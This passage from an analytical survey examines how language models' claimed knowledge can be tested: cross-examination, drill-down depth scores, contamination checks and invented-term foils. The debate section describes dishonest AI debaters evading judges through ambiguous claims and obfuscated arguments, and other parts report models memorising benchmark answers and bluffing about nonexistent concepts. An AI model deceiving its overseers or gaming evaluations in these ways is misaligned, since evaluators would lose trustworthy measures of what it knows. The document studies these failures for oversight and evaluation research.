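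Tan and colleagues then tested several ways to detect errors. One of these, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost by definition, since answers that never vary have no variation to measure. Less obviously, other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. Having the model judge whether its own answer was true scored only 0.53 to 0.75 on them.

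Cross-examination differs from repeating a question, because a model that answers "eight vertices" 16 times might still reveal its error when asked about edges. Tan and colleagues showed that agreement between repeated answers is poor evidence of correctness, but they didn't test whether cross-examination fails on the same errors.

They leave the cause of these errors open but mention common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) suggests another, that models learn false statements from answers they generate themselves during later training. Its experiment turns such statements into multiple-choice questions and uses false statements about questions held out of training as a control.

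### When errors are rare

The precision of a cross-examination depends on how many of the claims are false to begin with. If $p$ is that share, $r$ is the recall and $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate (the share of true claims that the examiner rejects), then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

On LAMA, 19.1% of ChatGPT's claims were false, or 191 in every 1,000. A majority vote of three examinations had a recall of 75.8%, so it rejected about 145 of those 191 false claims. Its precision was 86.6%, so it also rejected about 22 of the 809 true claims, a false alarm rate of about 2.8%.

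Suppose a stronger model makes only 20 false claims in 1,000, while the examiner's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. The examiner rejects about 15 of the 20 false claims and 27 of the 980 true ones. Its precision falls to $15/42$, or about 36%, so most of the claims it rejects are true. Precision would return to 86.6% only if the false alarm rate fell to about 0.24%.

A rejection would still be useful in that situation, because someone with a textbook could look up 42 claims instead of 1,000 and find three quarters of the errors. But the examiner couldn't treat the rejection alone as refuting the model's claim to competence.

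The assumption of unchanged rates is doubtful, and it could be wrong in either direction. When Cohen and colleagues gave GPT-3 three Wikipedia passages with each question from Natural Questions, its accuracy rose from 50.1% to 66.4%. Their precision and recall figures imply that the false alarm rate fell from 20% to about 5.5%. If a stronger model cut the example's 2.8% false alarm rate by the same factor, precision would be about 67% instead of 36%. But Tan and colleagues' results suggest that larger models' errors are more stable and so harder to expose. If recall halved and the false alarm rate stayed at 2.8%, precision would fall to about 22%.

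The false-alarm rate also depends on the subject. With ChatGPT in both roles, it was 2.8% on LAMA but 15% on PopQA, where the model was much less accurate. An examiner testing a system's weakest field should therefore expect more false alarms than on familiar facts.

### Questioning separate copies

In the protocol of Cohen and colleagues, the examinee's context includes its claim and its earlier answers, so it can make each new answer consistent with them. The examiner can prevent this by starting a new conversation for each question. For example, it can ask in one conversation how many vertices an octahedron has and in another how many edges, so the model gives each answer without access to the other.

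Asking separate copies of a model the same question works well for catching invented answers. Suppose the model hasn't learned the year of a treaty and picks one of ten plausible years at random. Within one conversation, it will probably stick to its first choice, but three separate copies would all pick the same year only 1% of the time. If the model has firmly learned the wrong year, however, the copies will agree every time, because they all learned the same thing.

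Questioning separate copies also avoids challenging a model's answer, which can make it change a correct one. But each question then has to make sense by itself. If one copy takes "the largest city" to mean population and another takes it to mean area, they will disagree without either being wrong.

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way. They used this finding to build a detector that combines signals from inside both models. An outside examiner of a commercial product can't do that, but anyone can put the same question to two models and compare the answers. The 9.6% comes from one pair of older models, and models trained on more similar data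 might share more of their errors.

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) applies both ideas to longer answers. The method rewords the prompt, for instance by breaking it into smaller prompts, and collects new responses. A model then compares each passage of the original answer with a new response and marks the passage as compatible, incompatible or neutral. Checking each passage helps because a long answer may contain one wrong sentence among many right ones.

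### Cross-examination in AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two copies of a system argue over a question in short statements while a human judges which copy gave the most true and useful information. The aim is to let people supervise systems on tasks too complicated for them to judge directly.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports on trials from around 2020 in which people played the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters often escaped by making ambiguous statements and choosing the meaning later. Suppose a debater argues that a week has eight days, because there are five days from Monday to Friday and three from Friday to Sunday. Each count is right if it includes Friday, but adding them counts Friday twice. A judge who hears only a dispute about one of the counts may never notice the double counting.

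Barnes and Christiano's solution is to save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about which part of the argument the debate later examined. In the example, the opponent asks whether each count includes Friday. If the copy says both do, the opponent attacks the total. If it says only one does, the opponent attacks the other count. If the copy contradicts what the debater said later, the opponent can show the judge both answers.

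In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge has limited power, ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class believed to be much larger, in which even checking a proposed solution may take exponentially long. Real debaters have limited computing power, and for this reason Barnes and Christiano came to think their earlier hopes had been too optimistic.

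### Arguments too long to check

They ran into a problem they call an obfuscated argument, which is long and has a flaw somewhere. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the flaw. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, though nobody has published what they are. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors other than itself. The argument has two steps: there is no such factor below some number $X$, and there is none above it.

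At least one step must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, she could use the answers to find the factors. Questioning a saved copy doesn't help, because the copy can repeat both steps without contradicting itself. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. But they found less obvious arguments of the same kind for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs.

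Spot checks aren't much use either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 at random finds the flaw 2% of the time. Honest arguments can be long too, so the judge can't simply distrust all long ones. In the trials, some honest arguments had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to decide correctly. Even if 30 steps were each 99% certain and independent, the chance that all of them held would be about 74%.

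An examiner who questions an AI system about a long proof or engineering calculation can ask for the reason behind any one step, and get a good answer, without learning much about the whole. Cross-examination works best on claims with consequences that the examiner can check in a few questions.

### Newer interrogators

Several later methods make the examiner's job more precise. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer is consistent with its other answers. It breaks the explanation into simple statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, then writes yes-or-no questions along with the answers that would be consistent with the explanation. Because the expected answers are fixed in advance, the result depends less on the examiner's impression of the conversation, which caused the error in the octahedron examination. A false explanation can still pass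 if the model's other answers agree with it.

*PICon* (2026) interrogates AI systems that play a person with an invented biography. If the persona has a job, the questioner asks for the company, the job title, the manager's name, the office location and the route to work. *PICon* checks the answers for contradictions and for names of things that don't exist. The second check catches an invented employer even if the persona's story never changes. *PICon* also treats hedging and vagueness as warning signs, which seems risky because a real person might be vague about a former manager too.

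*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a judge that reads one question and one answer and estimates the probability that the answer contains invented information. The judge asks no questions of its own and has no reference material. It is instructed to look for contradictions within the answer, suspiciously specific details, false confidence and conflicts with well-known facts. The last check relies on the judge's own knowledge of the field in place of an answer key.

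*HalluHard* (2026) also uses a conversation but doesn't rely on consistency between answers. A model playing the user writes follow-up questions about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, and the examinee has to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside the coding tasks, the grader checks whether each cited reference is right and whether it supports the claim. This can catch an error even when the examinee repeats it in every answer.

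## How do follow-up questions measure depth of knowledge?

An examiner who drills down moves from the original claim into the details of whatever the examinee has just mentioned, whereas a cross-examiner keeps coming back to the same claim. If an answer about treating influenza mentions oseltamivir (Tamiflu), for example, an examiner who is drilling down can ask which mutations let the virus resist the drug.

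Sheppert (2026) automated the procedure in *DepthCharge* and used it to test five language models. In *You're Hired* (2026), by contrast, a small model interviews other models for a place on a team by asking four questions, each about a different ability, such as programming or factual knowledge. This tests a wider range of abilities but can't show the limits of any one of them.

### How DepthCharge works

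One model serves as both examiner and grader. A run goes like this:

1. The examiner picks starting topics within the field, such as the causes, symptoms and types of influenza.
2. For each topic, it searches for a fact that it can verify from a published source, then writes a question with that fact as the answer.
3. The examinee answers.
4. The grader checks whether the answer contains the fact.
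5. After a correct answer, the examiner extracts the concepts that the examinee mentioned and asks about those at the next level. A wrong answer ends that line of questioning.

The source of the facts sets the difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 use Wikipedia summaries, and levels 4 to 6 use the detailed sections of Wikipedia articles. Levels 7 to 9 use professional material such as clinical guidelines, levels 10 to 12 use peer-reviewed research, and deeper levels use publications from the last two years. Sheppert calls these tiers common, textbook, professional, specialist and cutting edge. If the examiner finds no verifiable fact, it marks the question as failed, so a gap in the search results can shorten a run even if the examinee made no mistake.

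The examiner asks 30 questions at every level, divided evenly among the remaining lines of questioning. If ten lines remain, each gets three questions, and if only one remains, it gets all 30. This prevents a model with one remaining line from scoring 100% at a deep level by answering a single question. But 30 follow-ups to one answer about an enzyme provide less information than 30 questions on separate topics, so scores at the deepest levels are less certain than the sample size suggests.

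### The depth score

Let $A(d)$ be the share of questions at level $d$ that the examinee answers correctly. Survival to level $d$ is the product of the accuracies so far, and the expected valid depth (EVD) is the sum of the survivals:

$$S(d)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}A(i),\qquad \mathrm{EVD}=\sum_{d=1}^{D}S(d).$$

$D$ is the last level reached. The run stops when survival drops below 0.20.

In Sheppert's example, the examinee gets four of five questions right at level 1, so survival is 0.80. Those four lines of questioning continue to level 2, where two succeed, so survival falls to $0.80\times 0.50=0.40$. Those two continue to level 3, where one succeeds, so survival falls to $0.40\times 0.50=0.20$. The depth is the sum of the three survival values, $0.80+0.40+0.20=1.40$.

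This sum, the score, is the average number of right answers per line before the first mistake, up to the level where the run ends. Of the five lines, one fails immediately, two produce one right answer each, one produces two and one produces three. That is seven right answers over five lines, or an average of 1.4.

### What the five models scored

Sheppert doesn't name the five models, so nobody can match the scores to a product or say how later models compare. These are their depths in four fields:

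| Model | Medicine | Constitutional law | Ancient Rome | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.55 | 6.49 | 4.96 | 5.33 |
| B | 5.41 | 4.16 | 5.36 | 5.06 |
| C | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 6.06 |
| D | 4.85 | 6.94 | 5.24 | 6.21 |
| E | 3.52 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 3.45 |

Across the 20 runs, accuracy was 92–100% in the common tier, 52–84% in the textbook tier and 17–77% in the professional tier.

No model comes first in every field, but some of the leads are too small to mean much. Sheppert estimates a standard error of 0.3 for A's score in medicine. If the other scores are about as uncertain, the difference between any two has a standard error of about 0.4, so B's lead of 0.12 over D on ancient Rome could easily be chance. But A leads D by 2.70 in medicine and trails it by 0.88 in quantum computing, and chance would rarely produce both.

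Sheppert also argues that breadth and depth are distinct abilities, because average depth ranks the models differently from standard benchmarks. B is second of four models on MMLU but fourth in average depth, while D goes from fourth to second. In medicine, however, the depth scores rank the models in the same order as MMLU. The disagreement comes from the other three fields, so it may only mean that the models have different strong subjects.

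### How much of the spread comes from multiplication

Overall accuracy in the 20 runs ranged only from 73% to 87%, while depth ranged from 3.45 to 7.55. Sheppert presents the wider range in depth as variation that overall accuracy hides. But depth is calculated by multiplying accuracies, which magnifies small differences whatever their cause. Over the maximum of 15 levels, an examinee with a constant accuracy of 80% has a depth of about 3.2, and one with 90% has a depth of about 7.1. Constant accuracies between 81% and 91% would produce the whole published range of depths.

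Sheppert argues in defence that a user who asks a chain of follow-up questions loses trust after a wrong answer, so later successes shouldn't make up for early errors. This argument is reasonable for a user whose next question depends on the last answer, but much less so for one with ten unrelated questions.

Unlike plain accuracy, the score depends on where the errors fall. Accuracies of 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% over four levels give a depth of 2.75, while the same accuracies in reverse order give 1.25. A table of accuracy at each level would show the difference more directly and let a reader see whether a low score came from weak specialist knowledge or from a few mistakes at the start.

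The units of depth are also arbitrary. Each tier normally has three levels, which Sheppert calls passes. Model A's depth in medicine was 2.51 with one pass per tier and 12.18 with five. Readers therefore can't interpret a depth of 7.55 unless they know the number of passes per tier.

Dividing these depths by the number of passes gives nearly constant values of 2.51, 2.52 and 2.44. This is strange because more passes mean more chances to fail within each tier, so survival should fall much faster from one tier to the next. With A's reported accuracies in medicine (100% common, 76% textbook and 77% professional), a run with five passes per tier should stop at level 11 with a depth of about 7.6, but Sheppert reports 17 levels.

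### Figures that disagree

Several other published figures are hard to reconcile.

- **The top score.** The same accuracies for A in medicine give a depth of about 5.6 after nine levels, with survival down to 0.20. The last two levels can add at most 0.20 each, so the total should be about 6.0 instead of 7.55. Uneven accuracy within a tier couldn't close the gap.
- **Law.** Model D averaged 49% at the three professional levels in constitutional law. Three accuracies with that average multiply to at most $0.49^3\approx 0.12$, so the run should have ended by level 9 at the latest, and by level 8 if accuracy was even within each tier. The published table shows 11 levels.
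- **The stopping rule.** Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% extended A's run in medicine by one level, where survival was 11%. That should add 0.11 to the depth, but the reported depth rose by 0.57.
- **Margins of error.** Sheppert gives the 95% interval at 50% accuracy as plus or minus 12 percentage points in one place and 17 in another. For 15 right answers out of 30, 17 is correct.
- **Error counts.** Errors add up to 361 when Sheppert counts them by tier and 428 by model. Errors at the specialist levels might explain the difference, but the accuracies and numbers of levels in the main results imply about 925 errors in some 5,010 questions.

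Some rows are consistent. For example, D's tier accuracies in medicine imply a depth of about 4.8, close to the published 4.85. The discrepancies don't affect the idea of drilling down with follow-up questions, but they make the exact scores unreliable. Anyone who wants to use the method would do better to run Sheppert's public code than to quote the table.

### Who checks the answers, and what the questions test

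To see whether the verdicts depended on the grader, Sheppert had models from three families grade the same 100 answers. One pair agreed on 90 answers, and the other two pairs each agreed on 82. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 for the first pair and 0.58 and 0.59 for the others. All three graders agreed on 77 answers.

Sheppert reports that each grader produced the same ranking of the models. But 100 answers over 20 runs is an average of five per run, out of at least 180 questions, and five answers are too few to give a meaningful depth. The graders accepted between 66% and 70% of the answers, and the multiplication magnifies this small difference too. If a more lenient grader raised a constant accuracy from 80% to 84%, depth would rise from 3.2 to 4.2.

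No human specialist checked the questions or the grades, and none took the test. We therefore can't tell whether a depth of 7.55 in medicine is better or worse than a typical doctor's, and the expert claim, which compares a model with a qualified specialist, remains untested. Each model also received different questions. Two questions drawn from clinical guidelines can differ a lot in difficulty, and keeping both in the same tier only partly corrects for that.

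All the questions ask for facts, in forms like "What is", "Which" and "Name the", so they are easier to grade but mostly test depth of recall. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), which concerns how a chatbot can judge a person's expertise, suggests other follow-ups, such as asking for the difference between two closely related concepts, the consequence of something the person has said, or how the person's approach would change under a new constraint. Answering these takes more than naming one thing, so a grader can't check the answers against one stored fact. Since the models in the potemkin experiment could define concepts that they failed to apply, an examiner should include some of these questions even though they take longer to grade.

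### Does a right answer predict the next one?

Asking follow-up questions makes most sense if knowledge comes in clusters. For example, a person who can explain how a drug works probably also knows its main side effects. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) found reason to doubt that language models' knowledge is clustered in this way.

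"Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner" used GPT-4 to write 10,000 questions across 1,000 domains and grade eight models' answers. GPT-4 then wrote follow-ups to 1,000 of the answers that had received full marks. In one case, Flan-T5 correctly answered that silicon is the main material for semiconductor devices. When asked about silicon's advantages, it claimed that silicon is the most abundant element on Earth. Oxygen is more abundant, and abundance wouldn't explain why silicon makes a good semiconductor.

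The share of full-mark answers fell from 62.9% on the opening questions to 53.2% on the follow-ups for LLaMA-65B, and from 26.0% to 15.1% for Flan-T5. Models only received follow-ups on topics where they had already done well, so their scores should have risen if their knowledge were clustered. Bai and colleagues conclude that models lack the localised knowledge that people have.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this. GPT-4 had instructions to go deeper, so the follow-up questions were probably harder, which could hide a benefit from knowing the topic. A better test would ask the same follow-up questions of models that got the opening question wrong. ChatGPT, the strongest examinee, scored 99.3% and then 100%, so the questions were too easy to show anything about it.

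The experiment was more informative about grading. GPT-4 misgraded 18 of 100 answers to questions from an existing dataset, often because it couldn't answer the questions itself. When human experts checked 100 of its answers to its own questions, all were right. Limiting an examiner to questions it can answer improves its grading but prevents it from testing for knowledge it lacks. DepthCharge relaxes this limit by searching for facts, provided that the examiner can understand them.

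### Follow-ups as a check for memorised answers

Follow-up questions may also reveal whether a model has memorised a benchmark's answers. In *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an examiner starts from a benchmark question and then holds a conversation of up to five rounds about the knowledge behind it. The grader is separate from the examiner, so several graders can score the same conversation. The grader rates accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and can end the conversation early if an answer is empty, off topic or invented. Earlier answers count for more, and the first of five counts about 2.2 times as much as the last, but a good late answer can still make up for a bad early one.

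To test the idea, Yu and colleagues deliberately trained two versions of the small model LLaMA 2 7B on a science benchmark's test questions and compared them with a version trained without those questions.

| Version | Benchmark accuracy | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Test questions in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 |
| Test questions in pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 |

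The two models that had memorised the test did better on it and worse in conversation. But the conversation score also measures relevance and conciseness, which fell along with accuracy, so the extra training may have made the models worse at conversation in general. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 77.9 in conversation with a benchmark accuracy of only 57.8, which suggests that training for dialogue affects the score a lot.

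The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the judgments of three experts. However, Yu and colleagues measured this on single rounds taken out of the conversations, so it provides little evidence about whether five rounds together measure depth.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the cheating experiment in *JudgeAgent* with a cleaner measure, marking each follow-up answer right or wrong. On questions that combine facts from several news articles, training on the test raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 48.8% to 88.5%, but raised its accuracy on the first round of follow-ups only from 28.3% to 29.6%. Results for the other models varied by a few points in either direction, but none gained nearly as much on the follow-ups as on the original questions. This is good evidence that fresh questions on the same material can expose memorised answers.

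### Adjusting the difficulty

DepthCharge makes the questions harder at fixed points, whereas JudgeAgent adjusts the difficulty to the examinee. JudgeAgent starts with three benchmark questions, then asks up to three rounds of follow-ups. A right answer earns 1 point for an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one. Benchmark questions without a difficulty label count as medium. The next question is easy if the average score over all questions so far is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 but no more than 1, and hard if it is above 1.

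Suppose an examinee gets two of three unlabelled questions right. Its average score is $3/3=1$, so the next question is medium. If it gets the medium question right, its average rises to $4.5/4\approx 1.13$ and the next question is hard. If it then gets the hard question wrong, its average drops to $4.5/5=0.9$ and the examiner returns to a medium question. The examiner therefore asks few questions at levels where the result is already clear.

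Shi and colleagues had no independent measure of each model's knowledge to compare with the verdicts. They used GPT-4.1, which also wrote and graded the questions, to turn each examination into suggestions for the examinee, then asked the original questions again. On medical exam questions, GLM4-Flash's score rose from 80.1% to 92.8%. Suggestions from examinations without follow-up rounds raised it only to 86.5%, so the follow-ups seem to have found some real gaps in its knowledge.

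The evidence is indirect, because a grader that knows the right answer can hint at it without stating it. To address this, Shi and colleagues gave models suggestions from other questions on related topics. GLM4-Flash improved by 7.1 points with these suggestions, compared with 9.1 when they came from the same questions, so hints about particular answers can't explain most of the gain. But advice can help even when the grader's verdict is inaccurate. For example, a general reminder about abdominal injuries could help a model whose actual weakness was something else.

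### Can the examinee steer the examination?

If the examiner asks only about what the examinee mentions, the examinee can do well by mentioning only what it knows. Suppose X answers 95% of questions correctly in half of a field and none in the other half, while Y answers 85% correctly throughout. The examiner picks the starting topics from the whole field, so X gets only 47.5% right at level 1. After that, X mentions only concepts from the half it knows and gets 95% right at each level. Over 15 levels, X's depth is 5.1 and Y's is 4.4, even though Y would do far better on questions from across the field.

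Sheppert replies to this objection that such behaviour is desirable. A model that limits its answers to what it can support is less likely to invent things, and a test that rewards this restraint encourages more reliable products.

That is a fair point about how models should behave, but the measurement is still flawed. A hospital that wants to know whether a model understands cardiology needs to know about the parts the model avoids. Those parts matter most when the claim is competence in every field. A model can also steer the examiner without any strategy, since short answers offer fewer concepts to pursue than long ones.

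The more closely follow-up questions track an examinee's answers, the more control the examinee has over them. In *PolyInterview* (2026), a system for practising job interviews, ten human experts rated machine-written follow-up questions 4.65 out of 5 for relevance, but only 3.28 for dependence on the candidate's answer and 3.13 for diagnostic depth. The experts rated only four examples, and the candidates were people, but the ratings suggest that an automatic examiner may probe less deeply than it appears to. If so, an examinee would have less chance to steer the questions, but the examiner would also lose much of the benefit of adapting them.

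In JudgeAgent, the examinee's answers affect only the difficulty of the follow-ups. The topics come from a network that Shi and colleagues built from reference texts by linking concepts that appear in the same text. They criticise KIEval and a similar method, LLM-as-an-Interviewer, for staying close to one starting question and relying on the examiner's own knowledge. In one example, a question about a closed abdominal injury led to questions about splenic rupture and duodenal injury. GLM4-Flash kept failing when duodenal injury came up, and the examiner could find this weakness without the model mentioning the subject first.

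An examiner could take half of the follow-ups from the examinee's answers and half from related topics the answers left out. If the examinee did much better on the follow-ups from its own answers, its depth score would apply to the topics it had chosen, not to the whole field.

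## Do invented terms and false premises expose bluffing?

Every question in DepthCharge and JudgeAgent has a correct answer, so an examinee that doesn't know the answer may still guess it. An examiner can also ask about something that doesn't exist. An examinee that explains it anyway is probably bluffing, and the examiner can tell without being a specialist. Psychologists used this technique on people long before language models existed.

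### The over-claiming method

Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, gave students a list of 150 names and terms from ten areas, such as fine arts, law and the physical sciences. The students rated their familiarity with each one from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The researchers had made up thirty of the items, three in each area, as foils.

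Someone who claims to know everything gets all the real items right, so the researchers had to look at real items and foils together. Let $H$, the hit rate, be the share of real items that a person claims to know, and $F$, the false alarm rate, the share of foils. The standard measure of how well the person tells them apart is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

Here $z(p)$ is the value below which a proportion $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.95)=1.645$. Someone who claims to know foils as often as real items has a $d'$ of zero.

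| Examinee | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.645 + 0.253 = 1.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 |

B claims to know fewer terms than A but is better at telling real terms from invented ones. If half the terms a user asks about are real, a term that A claims to know is real 70% of the time, compared with 94% for B. However, a term that A denies knowing is invented 92% of the time, compared with 83% for B.

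Paulhus and colleagues also calculated each person's general tendency to claim familiarity, which they called bias. Among 137 students, $d'$ predicted IQ test scores and bias predicted narcissism. In another experiment, students who knew that the list contained foils claimed less familiarity. In a third, students claimed more when told to make a good impression, even though all of them had been warned about the foils. The false alarm rate therefore depends on the situation as well as knowledge.

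In an early trial with 44 students, people who over-claimed in one area tended to do so in the others. If language models are similar, a model's acceptance of an invented chemical may reflect a general habit of over-claiming and show very little about its knowledge of chemistry.

### Choosing the foils

*Vocabulary overclaiming* points out two weaknesses of such tests. The choice of foils affects how many people claim to know them, and claiming to know a real item doesn't prove that the person knows it.

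Foils that work on people may be too easy for a language model. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports giving OpenAI's GPT an over-claiming questionnaire with foils such as "choraline", which sounds like chlorine. GPT scored perfectly the first two times, and the researchers dropped the measure. A perfect score is also awkward to analyse, because the false alarm rate is zero and $z(0)$ is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of foils claimed and 1 to the number asked. But with three foils in a field, this turns a perfect record into a false alarm rate of $0.5/4=12.5\%$.

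*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) distinguishes fake names that sound invented, such as the country "Karvistan", from those a model can recognize as fake only if it knows enough about the world. The second kind is more useful to an examiner, because a model can reject "Karvistan" by its sound alone.

An examiner can address the other weakness by asking the examinee to explain the real items it claims to know. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test set with 106 real concepts from seven specialist fields and 74 fabricated ones. GPT-4 compared each model's explanations of the real concepts with reference explanations and rated the model's familiarity from 1 to 9. A model that claimed to know a term but couldn't explain it would get a low rating.

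### A fabrication after three ordinary questions

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, places the foil at the end of a short examination. The examinee receives all, some or none of a reference text about a concept. GPT-5.1, as examiner, then takes it through five turns:

1. Explain the central idea.
2. Give a concrete example from the real world.
3. Give a detail that someone could check, such as a date, a name or a place.
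4. Comment on something that the examiner has invented but presents as real.
5. Answer a follow-up about the invention, which shows whether the examinee will add invented details of its own.

The first three turns narrow from the general idea to a single fact. If the examinee handles them well and then accepts the fabrication, complete ignorance of the subject can't be the reason.

The fabrications come from three pools: fictional experts (such as "Professor Eleanor Vance"), false claims (such as a reference to "the 1887 Copenhagen Accords"), and meaningless technical phrases (such as "the Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics). GPT-5.1 wrote them, and Baxi checked that they didn't exist, partly by searching Google Scholar.

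Baxi acknowledges that nobody calibrated how hard the fabrications are to spot, and they seem to test different things. A philosopher who knows the literature on the harm principle could reject the Mercer-Higgins exception with some confidence. But no philosopher knows the name of every professor, so a competent one might assume that Eleanor Vance exists and explain correctly why her thesis is wrong.

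The test covered nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and o4-mini, and eight concepts from different fields, such as Impressionism, natural selection and Newton's second law. Baxi ran each combination of model and concept five times, once with the full text, once each with the first 75%, 50% and 25% of it, and once with no text, for a total of 360 conversations. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 rated every answer for factual accuracy and coherence, both from 0 to 1. In about 18% of conversations, the answer to the fabrication was a clear failure, scoring below 0.5 for accuracy.

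The overall score is much harder to interpret:

$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{\mathrm{HOC}\times\mathrm{CRI}}{\mathrm{FAR}'+(1-\mathrm{SAS}')}$$

HOC is the largest share of the text that Baxi could remove while keeping accuracy at 0.7 or above. CRI is the average coherence across all text lengths. SAS′ is the average coherence of answers that were at least slightly accurate, and FAR′ is the average accuracy of answers with low coherence.

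Because FAR′ is in the denominator, a model's score falls as its less coherent answers become more accurate. GPT-5 scored $1\times 0.690/(0.982+0.310)=0.534$ and ranked seventh. If those answers had been half as accurate, it would have scored 0.86 and ranked third.

Baxi reports that the ability to reject fabrications strongly predicts the overall score, but the correlation is −0.817, so models that answered the fabrication more accurately had lower overall scores. The appendix shows negative correlations for the other four turns too. The top-ranked model, o4-mini, gave fluent but false answers 14% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-5. Baxi labels GPT-5 "brittle", but Baxi's own cut-off for that label is a score of 0.30 or less, and none of the nine models scored that low.

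An examiner can still use the five turns and ignore the ranking. Reporting the share of fabrications that a model accepts in each pool would be easier to understand. Repeating the test with an instruction to put accuracy first, which Baxi proposes as future work, would help show whether a model that plays along with a fictional professor is treating her as part of the conversation or has failed to notice that she is invented.

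### Sixty thousand invented terms

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) generates fake terms and names automatically. To make a technical term, it joins parts of real words and puts the result into a real phrase. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changes "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, it combines a common pattern with a rarer phrase from the same category, as in the invented historical event "Battle for Wagner".

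The program then searches for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources. It keeps only those with no exact match in any of four capitalisation styles. This left 62,411 concepts. Two human raters found the terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, though the invented names seemed less specific than real names.

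The questions either ask whether the concept exists or take its existence for granted and ask what it means, when it originated or where it was discovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as grader, decides whether the model declined to answer. Any other response counts as a hallucination. These are some of the hallucination rates on a sample of about 1,000 technical terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
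|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 3% of the invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but it gave a meaning for 35% of them. An examiner should therefore ask about invented terms in the same way as real ones, because asking whether a term exists hints that it may not.

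Some of the 35% may be harmless, however. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase could reasonably take it to mean a skin reaction to the drug. The scoring would count that answer as a hallucination. A term can be missing from 2.3 trillion tokens and still make sense, so someone who knows the field should check the foils.

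Specialised training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of a small Gemma model, had a hallucination rate of 47% on medical foils, against 90% for the general version. But a medical version of Mistral did worse than the general one (76% against 67%), and so did a legal version on legal foils (90% against 64%). Size had mixed effects too. On questions about meaning, the rate was 26% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 51% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Perhaps the larger model has more information about the parts of an invented term and can build a more convincing meaning from them, though Jung and Gonen didn't test this.

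They also read 64 of the responses that had declined to answer, and 11 contained a false statement about a related concept, so a model can recognise an invented term and still bluff about related concepts.

### Nonsense made from real vocabulary

A question can also be nonsense when every word in it is real. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a set of such questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. Others replied that its answers changed when the prompt told it to flag nonsense. That doesn't make the original answer any better, but it shows that GPT-3 could sometimes tell a nonsense question from a sensible one, even though it answered nonsense questions when it wasn't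 told to flag them.

*BullshitBench v2* (Peter Gostev, 2026) is a harder, specialised version of the same idea. It has 100 nonsense questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use 13 techniques, such as naming a plausible framework that doesn't exist or applying a real mechanism where it makes no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade each answer, giving 2 points for clear pushback, 1 for a partial challenge and 0 for accepting the nonsense.

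In early 2026, Arena, an organisation that publishes rankings of AI models, reported results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% and differed widely between developers.

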